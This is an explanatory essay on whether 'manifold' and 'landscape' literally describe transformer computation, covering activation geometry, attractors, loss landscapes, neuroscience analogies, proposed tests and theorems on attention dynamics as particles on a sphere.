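# Are "landscape" and "manifold" literal descriptions of transformer computation?

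## Activations, manifolds and landscapes explained

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and computes how likely each possible next word is. Almost all current LLMs are transformers, a type of neural network introduced in 2017. A transformer turns text into long lists of numbers and computes with them. Since a list of numbers can serve as the coordinates of a point in space, researchers often describe the inside of a model in geometric terms. Two especially common descriptions are that the points lie on curved surfaces, or *manifolds*, and that the model's state rolls through a *landscape* of hills and valleys until it settles in a low place.

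Some people use "landscape" and "manifold" as literal descriptions of what a transformer computes, and others use them as a mental picture. A manifold is a shape, while a landscape in the strict sense is a rule about motion, so one description could be literally true without the other. In a transformer, both would describe the activations, which are lists of numbers that change as the model computes.

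### The forward pass

A *forward pass* is one run of a text through the model. The model first cuts the text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (an ordered list of numbers) for each one. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes each layer as an attention block followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block.

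The attention block moves information between positions in the text, using several heads that work in parallel. For each token, a head computes a set of weights over that token and the earlier ones, multiplies each of their vectors by a matrix, and takes the weighted sum. A second matrix turns that sum into the head's output. For example, in "The trophy didn't fit in the suitcase because it was too big", a head could bring information about the trophy to the position of "it". The MLP block applies the same nonlinear function to each token's vector separately.

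Neither block overwrites the vector it takes in. Each adds its output to it:

x′ᵢ = xᵢ + Attention(x₁, …, xᵢ)

x″ᵢ = x′ᵢ + MLP(x′ᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the vector of the i-th token on entry to the layer, and x″ᵢ goes on to the next layer. The running vector is the *residual stream*. At any depth it equals the original token vector plus everything the blocks have added so far. (Real models also rescale the vector before each block takes it in. Elhage and colleagues leave this step, layer normalisation, out of their equations for simplicity.)

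After the last layer, another matrix converts the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. To write text, the software picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again. The numbers in the matrices are part of the model's *weights*. Training sets the weights, and they stay the same while the model is in use.

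The vector for one token at one layer is an *activation*. All the possible activations at a layer make up its *activation space*, also known as latent space. *Transformer Dynamics* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2025) studies Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model with 32 layers and a 4,096-dimensional activation space. The largest models have activation spaces with tens of thousands of dimensions. An activation is a point in its layer's space, and each block's output is an arrow that shifts the point.

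Elhage and colleagues observe that rotating the whole residual stream, along with every matrix that interacts with it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. The design therefore gives no single coordinate a special role, so researchers have a reason to look at the shape that many activations form together.

### Manifolds

A manifold is a set that looks like flat space of a fixed dimension when viewed closely enough around any point. For example, a circle of radius 1 in three-dimensional space is a one-dimensional manifold, since any short enough piece of it looks like a piece of a straight line. Its *intrinsic dimension* is one because a single number, the angle t, specifies where a point is on the circle. The surrounding space has three dimensions, and in that space the same point has the coordinates (cos t, sin t, 0).

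The *tangent space* at a point is the flat space that best fits the manifold near that point. For the circle, it is the line that just touches the circle there, running in the direction (−sin t, cos t, 0). For a sphere, it is a plane. As a point moves around the circle, the tangent line turns, and *curvature* is the amount it turns per unit of distance. For a circle, curvature equals 1 divided by the radius, so larger circles are closer to straight.

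Averaging two points on a curved manifold generally gives a point that is not on it. On a circle of radius 1, for example, two opposite points are 2 units apart in a straight line and about 3.14 units apart along the circle. The midpoint of the straight line is the centre, which is 1 unit from every point on the circle. If a model's activations for some property lie on a curve, moving an activation in a straight line from one value to another may therefore pass through activations that no ordinary text would produce.

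A figure of eight is not a manifold, because its crossing looks like a plus sign however far one zooms in, while everywhere else it looks like a line up close. It belongs to a wider class called stratified spaces, whose pieces can meet at joins.

To look for a manifold in a model, researchers choose a property that can take many values, collect activations from texts that differ in that value, and check whether the points fall along a low-dimensional shape. Goodfire, a company that works on interpretability (the study of how neural networks work inside), lists such findings in *The World Inside Neural Networks*. Activations for days of the week and months of the year form loops, and those for years in history form smooth curves. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) describes a curve for the number of characters so far in a line of text. The curve is intrinsically one-dimensional but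 twists through six dimensions of the activation space.

A manifold's shape is supposed to match something about the property it represents. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2025) makes this explicit by defining a feature as a *metric space*, which is a set together with a distance between any two of its members. In the set of months, for example, December is close to January and far from June. A loop of activations can reproduce those distances, whereas a straight line from January to December would put those two months farthest apart.

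The claim that activations lie on a manifold is trivially true unless it includes a particular shape or a dimension much lower than that of the activation space. Flat space is itself a manifold, so the entire 4,096-dimensional activation space qualifies. Even a precise version of the claim describes only where the activations are, not where they go next.

### Landscapes, attractors and basins

*Attractor and integrator networks in the brain* (Khona and Fiete, 2021) defines a dynamical system as a set of variables together with the rules for how they change over time. The values of the variables at one moment are the system's *state*, which is a point in a *state space*. Dynamical systems theory is the study of where the state goes over time.

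A landscape, taken strictly, assigns a height E(x) to every state x, such that the system never moves to a greater height:

E(next state) ≤ E(current state)

Such a function E is called an *energy function*, or Lyapunov function. A constant E satisfies the inequality trivially, so in practice people who say a system has a landscape mean that E decreases as the system moves. The system's rules of motion determine mathematically whether it has a useful energy function. Khona and Fiete note that one exists for a class of brain models in which any two neurons influence each other equally strongly.

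The usual illustration is a ball in a bowl, which ends up at the bottom wherever it starts. A ball in thick syrup is a better model, because it sinks slowly to the lowest point and stops. An ordinary ball overshoots and climbs part of the way up the far side before it settles, which the strict definition forbids if "height" means just the height of the ball.

The bottom of the bowl is an *attractor*, which Khona and Fiete define as the smallest set of states to which all nearby states eventually flow. Its *basin* is the set of all starting states that end up there. The Santa Fe Institute's entry on the *basin of attraction* compares it to a drainage basin, where all the surface water runs to the same low point. If two hollows sit side by side, the ridge between them separates their basins, and two balls released a millimetre apart on opposite sides of the ridge can end up in different hollows.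 Researchers can test for an attractor by pushing the system a little and seeing whether it comes back.

An attractor can be a repeating cycle as well as a single point. A clock's pendulum returns to its regular swing after a nudge, so the swing is an attractor. But the pendulum keeps passing through the same states, so no energy function can decrease throughout the swing. Finding that a system returns to some pattern of behaviour is therefore weaker evidence for a landscape than finding an energy function.

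An attractor can also be a manifold. Khona and Fiete describe networks whose stable states form a ring, which one can picture as a circular trough where the ball rolls to the bottom but can rest anywhere along it. Both metaphors describe this ring. The manifold metaphor can also apply without the landscape one, since a set of activations may lie on a circle only because of the inputs, with nothing to bring an activation back after a push.

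### The loss landscape is something else

Machine learning already has a landscape that everyone accepts. During training, a number called the *loss* measures how badly the model predicts its training text. Changing the weights changes the loss, so the loss is a function L(θ) of the full list of weights θ, and this function is the *loss landscape*. Nobody has to find out whether it exists, because the choice of loss and training text defines it. Training moves the weights across it in small steps, roughly according to the rule

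θ(next) = θ − η ∇L(θ)

where ∇L(θ) points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) plotted slices of this landscape for models with up to 170 million weights in *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?* They took the weights at successive points in training, shifted them in a random direction and recorded the loss. The loss rose steeply with the shift early in training and more gradually later, as the valley around the weights widened.

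The loss does not always fall during training. When Zhou and colleagues raised the learning rate to its full value within the first 16 steps, the loss jumped up. In a narrow valley, a step that is too long lands higher on the opposite side. For the simplest bowl-shaped valley, this happens when the learning rate exceeds 2 divided by the valley's sharpness. So the loss landscape certainly has heights, but training only approximately follows the downhill rule.

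The word "basin" also changes its meaning in this setting. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, conclude that the landscape "literally forms basins". They shifted the weights of several models in random directions and found that benchmark scores stayed almost the same up to a certain distance and collapsed beyond it. Their basin is a region of weights with nearly equal performance, and the experiment involves no movement toward a lowest point. The basin had a flat floor and steep walls when they scored each answer as right or wrong, but the surface was smooth when they used the probability of the text instead.

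The dispute is about an *inference landscape*, which is different from the loss landscape. *Inference* is the use of a trained model. The weights stay fixed during inference, so the model remains at a single point of the loss landscape while the activation or the text changes. An inference landscape would have to assign a height to every activation or every text, and the model, with its weights fixed, would have to move downhill on it. Training does not guarantee that any such function exists. Chen and colleagues derive a link between the size of a basin in the weights and how well a model withstands small changes to its input, but a stable output does not establish that any such height keeps falling.

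### Three kinds of motion

An inference landscape also needs a definition of one step. People use these pictures to describe at least three different kinds of motion, and often do not say which one they mean.

One kind of trajectory runs across layers, within one forward pass. Fernando and Guitchounts treat the residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B as a dynamical system, with depth as time, and report "attractor-like dynamics in the lower layers". *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) explains that the idea comes from the residual update, which adds a change to the old vector, as a computer does when it solves a differential equation in small steps. *Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces* (2026) takes the same view and describes the steps between layers with linear equations.

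Calling this a landscape is problematic because each layer has its own weights, so the rule of motion changes at each step. The motion also stops after a fixed number of layers, whereas an attractor is defined by where states *eventually* go. Fernando and Guitchounts acknowledge that transformers have no built-in dynamics in time.

Activations also change along the text, from one position to the next. *Chaos in reason* (Jaca, Török and Benedek, 2026) calls this "horizontal" motion, as opposed to "vertical" motion through the layers. The paper tracks the newest token's activation at one chosen layer as the model writes. The weights are the same at every step, which is closer to the textbook case of a dynamical system.

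The best-known valley in this literature is of this second kind. In *The idea that ChatGPT is simply “predicting” the next word* (2023), posted on the blog New Savanna and the forum LessWrong, Bill Benzon observed that ChatGPT's stories kept following the same five stages, from an opening situation through a disturbance to a celebration. If the model is a complex dynamical system, Benzon wrote, this trajectory is "a valley in the system's attractor landscape". Benzon credited the language to the physicist Stephen Wolfram and called it "a poorly learned third or fourth language for me". The post also associates the landscape with the model's 175 billion parameters, although these do not change while ChatGPT generates a story.

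One reply on LessWrong pointed out that the model carries no state from one token to the next except the text itself, so it has to rebuild any plan for the story each time. Benzon largely accepted this. There could still be a valley, but the text has to be part of the state. Because the text only gets longer, it never returns to an earlier state, so anyone looking for an attractor has to specify which summary of the text, or which activation, is supposed to recur.

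Goodfire's *Meandering on Manifolds* is also about motion along the text, but here the model reads stories instead of writing them. The researchers recorded activations from Llama 3.1 8B at the last token of each sentence, fitted a manifold to them, and traced how each story moved along it as its emotional tone changed. A drawing shows a hiker on a saddle-shaped surface, and the caption compares the model's computation to the hiker "traversing a curved landscape". This is a claim about a manifold, despite the word "landscape", because the hiker can walk uphill and nothing in the picture represents an energy function.

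The third motion is from one turn of a conversation to the next. People who test chatbots by trying out prompts often describe refusal as a well that the conversation falls into, and clever prompts as ways to skirt the well or reshape the ground. They may add that the ground shifts with every new token. Taken strictly, that claim is inconsistent with a landscape, because if the heights can change at every step, "downhill" no longer limits where the conversation can go.

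Khona and Fiete's definitions assume a system that runs on its own, but in a conversation, each new message from the user is an outside force. The assumption holds better when a model works on its own output. Jaca and colleagues cite such an experiment, in which a model repeatedly paraphrased text and ended up cycling through the same few versions.

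## The literal and heuristic readings, and what each predicts

Two researchers can both say that a model's activations for the months lie on a loop and mean different things by it. One may mean that a loop is a handy way to picture the activations, and the other that the model finds the month after March by moving around the loop. A statement of this kind can make any of four claims, which run roughly from weak to strong:

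- The *aid* claim is that the picture helps people think, for instance by suggesting experiments.
- The *summary* claim is that the geometry describes the data compactly. For the months, a single number (the position on the loop) would account for most of the difference between one month's activations and another's.
- The *use* claim is that the model's computation depends on the geometry, so that bending the loop into another shape would change what the later layers produce.
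- The *strict* claim is that the activations, or their motion, exactly meet the mathematical definition of a manifold or a landscape.

People who hold the heuristic reading accept the aid claim and usually the summary claim, but they doubt the use and strict claims or leave them open. The literal reading requires the use claim, and its fullest form also requires the strict claim.

Whether activations strictly form a manifold is a separate question from whether the model uses their shape. Suppose the activations for numbers formed a curve that split in two, with one branch for years and another for prices. The set would not be a manifold because of the fork, but later layers could still use the position along each branch. Activations could also form a perfect circle, which is a manifold, without any later layer using it. A plot would look the same whether or not the model used the circle.

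### What an analogy can do

Picturing a model's state as a ball on hilly ground is an analogy, and an analogy can be useful without holding in every respect. In the 1960s, the philosopher Mary Hesse sorted the properties in such a comparison into three groups, using terms that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) traces to John Maynard Keynes. The *positive analogy* is the properties the two things are known to share, and the *negative analogy* is those on which they are known to differ. The *neutral analogy* is the properties of the familiar thing that may or may not have a counterpart in the other. In a wooden model of an aeroplane, an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models*, the ratio of wing length to tail length is a positive analogy and the wood is a negative one. Scientists use the model to investigate the neutral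 properties, each of which turns out to be positive or negative.

The ball and the forward pass both have a state that changes step by step. They differ in that the ball rolls over fixed ground with no set end, whereas the forward pass has changing ground and a set end. The neutral analogy includes whether some height falls at every step and whether the state returns after a push. *The Technology of Analogical Models* (2022), a study of the economist Irving Fisher's models of money, argues that Hesse paid too little attention to the negative properties. They matter here too, because someone who forgets that the forward pass stops may assume that the state has time to settle.

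An analogy can also guide good research and still turn out to be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that some nineteenth-century physicists compared atoms to tuning forks, and so searched the light atoms emit for the frequency patterns of a vibrating object. Quantum theory later explained the light in an entirely different way. The entry also warns that a misleading analogy can become entrenched when people construct data to fit it. Manifolds carry this risk because a program that fits smooth curves to activations will return a smooth curve whatever the activations look like.

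Even a model that matches the data may contain geometry that the real system lacks. Researchers in Santa Cruz modelled a dripping tap as a weight that hangs from a spring and loses part of its mass whenever the spring stretches far enough. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the simulated drip pattern closely resembled the one they reconstructed from laboratory data. The model's equations have an attractor with infinitely fine detail, but the philosopher Peter Smith argued that this detail comes from the simplified mathematics and would disappear in a more realistic model. The aid claim and a fair part of the summary claim hold for the tap, but the strict claim about its attractor may be false.

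### Why a good summary may not be what the system uses

Neuroscientists have the same dispute about brains. They record many neurons at once and apply *dimension reduction*, which replaces the N recordings with a smaller number d of shared patterns. Humphries (2020), in *Strong and weak principles of neural dimension reduction*, distinguishes two ways to interpret the result. The weak principle, which corresponds to the summary claim here, is that the d patterns only help researchers simplify complicated recordings. The strong principle, which corresponds to the use claim, is that the brain itself computes with the d patterns and uses many more than d neurons only because single neurons are noisy and fragile.

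Humphries shows that choices in the analysis can make either principle look true. In a recording of about 10,000 neurons in mouse visual cortex, 128 patterns accounted for about 86% of the variance. That number could be too low, because the recording had only two frames per second and so merged spikes from different moments. It could also be too high, because the method fits flat spaces, and a curved surface takes up more flat dimensions than its intrinsic dimension. Humphries concludes that the question of the "true" dimension is ill-posed until the researcher has fixed all these choices.

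The choice of task also matters. *Neural manifold under plasticity in a goal driven learning behaviour* points out that most experiments are simple, and that this may be why the brain activity in them looks simple. The same problem arises with language models. If a researcher's prompts differ only in which month they mention, little else can make the activations vary, so finding a one-dimensional loop is less surprising.

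Even a summary that survives all these checks may describe something that the system does not use. As Humphries writes of the brain, finding a low-dimensional representation "does not of course mean that the brain uses it". In a transformer, one can see exactly how this could happen. Researchers often train a *probe*, a small separate program that predicts a property, such as the month, from an activation. A successful probe proves that the information is there. But later blocks read the activation through their own matrices. Let x be the activation for March, let x + v be the one for April, and let A be the matrix through which some later block reads them. If Av = 0, then

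A(x + v) = Ax + Av = Ax

so the block receives the same input for both months (ignoring the rescaling step before it). If this holds for every later block that could pass the information on, the probe can tell March from April and the model's output cannot depend on the difference.

Alternatively, the model might use the information but not the loop. A point on a circle has the coordinates (cos t, sin t), and a later block could read each coordinate separately, along its own fixed direction. This would fit the main rival to the manifold view, the *linear representation hypothesis*, according to which an activation is a sum of fixed directions, one for each feature, with only a few features present at a time. On that account, the circle is just the pattern that two directional features produce when the texts are about months. The circle itself would matter only if the computation treated points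 on it differently from other points in the same plane, such as its centre.

*Neural constraints on learning* (Sadtler, Quick and colleagues, 2014) tested the use claim in animals. Two macaque monkeys controlled a cursor on a screen through electrodes that recorded 85 to 91 neural units in the motor cortex. At the start of each day, the researchers found the ten-dimensional space that contained most of the units' shared activity, and mapped it to the cursor's velocity in a way the monkey could use easily. They then changed the mapping. After some changes, the monkey could still do the task with its usual patterns of activity, but each pattern moved the cursor differently. Other changes required patterns outside the ten-dimensional space.

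In both cases the monkeys' control got worse at first. They regained it within the session when the new mapping stayed inside the usual space, but mostly failed to when it did not. When the researchers restored the original mapping, the monkeys were briefly clumsy after practising a mapping inside the space, a sign that they had learned something, but not after practising one outside it. Sadtler and colleagues made sure that the two kinds of change were equally disruptive at first, rotated the mapping by similar angles and required similar adjustments from individual units.

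The experiment is good evidence that the low-dimensional space reflects a real limit on what the network can do, at least over a few hours. Sadtler and colleagues write that such projections "are not only visualization tools". But their "intrinsic manifold" is a flat space, and they chose ten dimensions for consistency, although the best estimate ranged from 4 to 16 on different days. They decline to say what the true dimension is. So the result supports something close to the use claim but doesn't address the strict one. It also concerns which patterns the brain can produce, rather than how other brain areas read them. Humphries counts it in favour of the strong principle, but adds that evidence of the same constraint on natural learning would be more compelling.

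An experimenter has more freedom with a transformer, because a program can replace an activation with an unusual one partway through the forward pass and then run the remaining layers. The model doesn't have to learn to produce the unusual activation first.

### Who holds which view

Goodfire makes the most prominent case for the use claim. Its essay *The World Inside Neural Networks* states that "geometric structures are the data structures of neural networks", and that nobody can fully understand the computation without them, just as nobody could fully explain how a laptop sorts a list without knowing what bits are. Goodfire also expects the geometry to give better control of models. To illustrate this, its researchers trained a small model to predict the next image of a car on a hill. The model's vectors for the car's positions formed a curve. When the researchers moved a vector along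 the curve, the car in the predicted image moved smoothly over the hill. When they moved it in a straight line, the image became garbled or the car jumped to another place. This is direct evidence that the model uses the geometry, but its world is very simple, and position is one of the few things that can vary in it.

Another of Goodfire's examples supports only the summary claim. The researchers found a curve in a language model's activations that orders words by how well they rhyme with "-ore". They compared it with the output of a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks activations into many learned directions. The tool needed 23 directions to reconstruct the curve. Their labels included words beginning with "Hor" and party names in legal opinions, and none was about rhyme. One curve is easier to understand than 23 directions, but the comparison does not show that the model uses the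 curve to choose a rhyme. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* takes the middle position that features and geometry are both valid descriptions of the same computation, and that the geometry is simpler when it can be found.

*Epistemology of Generative AI* (Levin, 2026) gives a more philosophical version of the literal reading, calling high-dimensional geometry the system's "operational medium" and "not a convenient metaphor". Levin argues this because a neural network turns every input into vectors, and attention computes geometric relations between them. Both facts hold for every transformer by design. They make the space literal, but they do not imply that the activations lie on a curved surface inside it. Most of the geometric properties Levin cites belong to high-dimensional spaces in general. For example, when n is large, a vector with n components drawn independently from a standard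 normal distribution almost always has a length close to √n. Only the property Levin calls "manifold regularity" concerns where a trained model's activations lie.

The central hypothesis of *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Mabrok, 2026) is the strict claim that at each layer, every activation that any text could produce lies on a single smooth, connected manifold of finite extent, whose dimension is far lower than that of the activation space. On its own, this hypothesis excludes almost nothing. A model with a maximum text length can take in only finitely many texts, so it has only finitely many possible activations at each layer, and a smooth closed curve can pass through any finite set of points. Any such model, even an untrained one, would therefore satisfy the hypothesis with a one-dimensional manifold that twists sharply from point to point. To exclude more, the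 hypothesis needs a limit on how sharply the manifold may bend, or on how its estimated dimension changes as more texts are added. Mabrok measures both dimension and curvature in six models, and those measurements can count for or against the claim.

Mabrok also proposes a way to measure distance that depends on the model's output. Let h be an activation after the last layer, p the list of next-token probabilities that it leads to, and W the matrix that turns activations into token scores. The squared length of a small change δ is then

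δᵀG(h)δ, where G(h) = Wᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)W

and diag(p) is the matrix with p along its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. This quantity is the variance of the changes in the token scores, weighted by the model's own probabilities. If δ raises all the scores equally, the probabilities stay the same and the length is zero. The formula gives "distance" a meaning that matters to the model's behaviour. It works at every point of the activation space, though, on the supposed manifold or off it, so having such a distance is no evidence for the manifold.

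Heavy use of mathematics does not always imply a literal reading. *The Geometry of Semantic Space* describes the whole transformer, including its training, in terms of differential geometry. It starts from a different manifold, the line of token positions in the text. But it calls the geometry "the map, not the territory" and offers it as a vocabulary that yields testable predictions, which is a summary claim, though an ambitious one.

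Opinions about landscapes vary just as much. *Depth-Wise Inference Dynamics in Transformers* (2026) uses "basin" as a label for a region of states that lead to similar outputs, and states that this is not a basin of attraction in the classical sense. *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (2026) posits two basins of attraction during text generation, one for correct continuations and one for hallucinated ones. It assumes a rule F that maps the activation at a given layer for one token to the activation at that layer for the next. F can only be an approximation because, as with Benzon's valley, an exact rule would need a state that includes the text so far.

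### Predictions and tests

Different evidence would refute each of these positions. The table gives six testable predictions.

| Prediction | Claim it tests | Test | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The activations look smooth up close and have one fixed dimension | Strict (manifold) | Estimate the dimension around many points and at several scales | The dimension differs from place to place, or joins remain at fine scales |
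| Changes along the curve work better than changes of equal size off it | Use (manifold) | Move an activation the same distance both ways and compare the outputs | Changes off the curve work equally well |
| Removing any part of the curve does damage | Use of the whole curve | Flatten or delete one part at a time and repeat the task | The model does just as well without some parts |
| An energy falls at every step | Strict (landscape) | Write down the energy function first, then compute it on new runs | The energy rises at some steps |
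| The state returns after a disturbance | Attractors and basins | Push the state by a known amount and let the model continue | The gap stays the same or grows |
| The geometry predicts new cases that a rival description gets wrong | Summary or use, depending on what it predicts | Fit both descriptions to one set of cases and compare them on another | The rival does as well or better, and is no more complex |

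The dimension test requires a standard for what counts as low. Humphries suggests comparing the data with artificial data that has no low-dimensional structure, or checking whether the patterns found in one part of a recording can reconstruct another part. Humphries also proposes recording from more and more neurons. The number of dimensions should level off if the strong principle is right and keep growing if the weak one is. One could run a similar test on a language model by adding more varied texts.

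Changes on and off the curve must be the same size for a fair comparison, because any large enough change can break a model. On a circle of radius 1, moving an activation a sixth of the way round shifts it by exactly 1 unit in a straight line. Moving it to the centre also shifts it by 1 unit. If the months lay on this circle and the model used it, the first change should turn March into May, and the second should give an answer that fits no month well. If the model used only the two coordinates, as separate directions, the centre would have no special reason to cause trouble, because it would just be a point where both features are zero. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, who ran comparisons of this kind for Goodfire, stress that the geometry of a model's activations need not match the geometry of its behaviour, which is why a match would be informative.

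Removing parts of the curve tests whether the model uses all of it. A model could depend on a curve's general direction but not on its finer bends. Finding that the model doesn't use one bend would refute the claim that it uses the whole curve the researcher drew, but not the claim that it uses a curve.

The energy test is informative only if the researcher chooses the energy function in advance. The number of layers remaining, for example, falls at every step in every transformer. It satisfies the definition if the state includes the layer number, but it doesn't explain where the activation goes. A useful energy function has to be a formula in the activations themselves, and it has to keep falling on texts that were not used to find it.

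*Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) discusses associative memories, which are networks that restore a stored pattern from a damaged copy. Classical associative memories have an energy function, with the stored patterns at its low points. But training can also create basins in networks with asymmetric connections, where the usual energy function does not exist. A basin is a set of states from which the network settles into the same pattern, so the network can recover from a disturbance that keeps it inside the basin. On this view, a memory needs basins but not an energy function, so a language model might have basins even if researchers looked for an energy function and failed to find one.

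The aid and summary claims are harder to test with a single experiment. A picture fails as an aid if experiments based on it are repeatedly unproductive, or if it hides differences that matter. A summary fails if it describes new activations poorly, or if a simpler description does as well. Neither claim predicts how altering an activation will affect the model, so a failed intervention would not count against them. A series of interventions that succeed because they follow the geometry would count against a purely heuristic reading. The answer may also differ between parts of a model. Humphries takes a mixed view of the brain, in which both principles are at play.

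The comparison with a rival is the easiest test to get wrong, because a correct prediction is not evidence for geometry if ordinary algebra gives the same one. *The Geometry of Semantic Space* includes an example. Many models rescale each vector with RMSNorm, which divides it by √(m + ε), where m is the average of the vector's squared components and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The framework treats this step as smoothing out the tip of a cone, and predicts that a certain measure of sensitivity scales as ε^(−1/2). The measured exponent is exactly −0.5. But when the vector is close to zero, so is m, and RMSNorm multiplies the vector by about 1/√ε, so the exponent follows from the formula without any geometry.

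Another prediction in the same work concerns overwriting one of the two main matrices in each MLP block with a mirrored copy of the other. Doing this to a fully trained model made the vectors grow about 12,000-fold, while a model trained with the mirrored matrices from the start was stable. This result is more striking, but a plain account also predicts trouble only in the first case, because the rest of the trained model had adapted to the original matrix.

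A better test would predict a case left out of the fit. For example, a researcher could fit a loop to the activations for every month except May, and predict that the activations for May lie about halfway between those for April and June along the loop. The researcher could then write the predicted vector into the model and see whether it behaves as if the text had mentioned May. A description that gives each month its own unrelated direction provides no way to predict the activations for May from those for the other months.

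## Theory: when attention moves downhill on an energy function

Mathematicians can prove whether a system has an energy function if its rules of motion are simple enough. For attention, some weights give a landscape in the strict sense, where every state moves downhill to a resting point, while others make such a landscape impossible.

### Tokens as particles

The standard mathematical model keeps attention and normalisation but leaves out the MLP blocks. It also treats depth as continuous time, as though the network had infinitely many layers that each changed the activations by an infinitely small amount. *A mathematical perspective on Transformers* (Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues, 2023) uses this model to study how tokens cluster.

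Each token's vector becomes a particle. Normalisation fixes the vector's length, so the particle moves on the surface of a sphere. As Burger, Kabri and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of mean-field models arising from self-attention dynamics in transformer architectures*, point out, RMSNorm also multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor, which stretches the sphere into an ellipsoid. On a sphere of radius 1, the i-th token moves according to

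dxᵢ/dt = Projᵢ( Σⱼ αᵢⱼ V xⱼ )

αᵢⱼ = exp(β (Qxᵢ)·(Kxⱼ)) / Σₖ exp(β (Qxᵢ)·(Kxₖ))

The *query* matrix Q and the *key* matrix K determine the attention weight αᵢⱼ, which is how much token i draws on token j. The number β controls how strongly the weights favour the best match, and at β = 0 all the weights are equal. The *value* matrix V turns each token's vector into the vector it contributes to the others. Projᵢ removes the part of the sum that points along xᵢ, so the token stays on the sphere as it moves.

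### The gradient theorem

Geshkovski and colleagues showed that for certain weights, the tokens in this model always climb a single function. Mireles James (2026), in *From Low-Dimensional Chaos to High-Dimensional Dynamics in Self-Attention Systems*, gives a version of the theorem that covers ellipsoids too. On the unit sphere, with β above zero, it has three conditions:

- Q, K and V are the same at every depth.
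- The matrix P = QᵀK is symmetric, so that xᵀPy = yᵀPx for all vectors x and y.
- V = P.

(On an ellipsoid xᵀWx = 1, the last condition becomes WV = P.) Let X be the state of all the tokens together. Under these conditions, the tokens climb

H(X) = (1/2β) Σᵢⱼ exp(β xᵢᵀP xⱼ)

so E = −H is an energy function in the strict sense.

The proof takes a few lines. With the other tokens held still, the vector that gives the steepest increase in H for token i is Σⱼ exp(β xᵢᵀPxⱼ) Pxⱼ, projected onto the sphere. If V = P, this is exactly the token's velocity multiplied by Zᵢ, the denominator in its attention weights. Each token therefore moves in its own uphill direction, and

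dH/dt = Σᵢ Zᵢ |dxᵢ/dt|² ≥ 0

Since every Zᵢ is positive, H stops rising only when all the tokens have stopped moving. The symmetry of P matters because each token appears in H as both a query and a key, and the two roles pull it in the same direction only if P is symmetric.

A simple example has two tokens on a circle, with β = 1 and with P and V both equal to the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. If φ is the angle between the tokens, then H = e + exp(cos φ). This is about 3.09 when the tokens are on opposite sides of the circle, 3.72 when they are a quarter-turn apart and 5.44 when they coincide. Tokens that start less than 180 degrees apart move together until they meet, while tokens exactly 180 degrees apart stay where they are. If V were −P, H would fall over time instead of rising, and the tokens would spread apart.

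Every trajectory converges to a state of rest, and none can cycle. Mireles James shows this using the Łojasiewicz inequality, a result about smooth functions of the type H belongs to. The inequality is needed because a state whose height never rises could still move forever around a flat valley floor.

In the two-token example, the landscape is lowest where both tokens have the same vector. A language model at that point could no longer distinguish between its tokens. If this landscape described a real model, the forward pass would have to end well before the lowest point.

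### Why ordinary training does not meet the conditions

Most language models learn separate weights for each layer, which breaks the first condition. Alcalde, Riedl and colleagues (2026) note in *Quantifying Concentration Phenomena of Mean-Field Transformers in the Low-Temperature Regime* that most of the theory assumes constant weights anyway. They justify this assumption by pointing to Universal Transformers and ALBERT, which use the same weights at every layer.

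Symmetry means that any two tokens match equally well in both directions. There is little reason to expect this in language. In the sentence about the trophy and the suitcase, the position of "it" needs information from "trophy" more than "trophy" needs information from "it". *The underlying structures of self-attention* (2025) measures the symmetry of the query-key product in trained models. It finds that encoder-only models, which process a whole text in both directions, are more symmetric than decoder-only models, which predict the next token. Nearly all chatbots are decoder-only, so they belong to the less symmetric group.

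The requirement that V match P is even stranger. The query-key product determines where information comes from and the value matrix determines what information moves, but the theorem requires one matrix to do both. For tokens in a plane, the two matrices have eight entries in total, and the conditions let training set only three of them freely, so almost any small change to the weights would violate the conditions. The training loss has no term that favours a match, and Mireles James expects the conditions to fail in general.

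Burger and colleagues also accept that learned matrices need not be symmetric, but they expect the symmetric part to determine the long-run behavior. That is plausible. The theorem's conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so when they fail, some other energy function could still decrease along every trajectory. Ruling out every energy function requires an example of motion that is impossible on any landscape.

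### Three tokens that circle for ever

Mireles James provides a whole family of such examples. One member has three tokens on the unit circle and the value matrix

A = [[0.5, −1], [1, 0.5]]

with any Q, K and β. Suppose that all three tokens start at the same point. The average of three identical vectors is the same whatever the attention weights, so each token at x receives Ax. At the point (1, 0), for example, Ax is (0.5, 1). The projection removes the 0.5, because it points along the token's own vector, and leaves (0, 1). This pushes the token anticlockwise at speed 1. The same thing happens at every other point on the circle, so the three tokens travel round together and return to their starting point after a time of 2π.

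They also attract their neighbours. The eigenvalues of A, which describe how it stretches and turns vectors, are 0.5 ± i. For eigenvalues a ± iκ, Mireles James proves that the tokens go round once in time T = 2π/κ, and that small gaps between them shrink by a factor of e^(−aT) in that time. Here the factor is e^(−π), or about 0.04, so tokens that start 0.1 radians apart are about 0.004 radians apart after one turn.

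The state keeps returning to where it was, so no function can decrease throughout the motion, and this system has no landscape. A function that measures the gaps between the tokens would decrease as they come together, but it would stay constant around the circle and would not explain the motion there.

The result holds for any Q and K, so making the query-key product symmetric does not restore the energy landscape. The result also bears on what Burger and colleagues expect. The symmetric part of A is half the identity matrix, which on its own would draw nearby tokens together and leave them at rest. With A itself, the tokens come together but then circle indefinitely. This circling state is an attractor with a basin, even though the system has no energy function.

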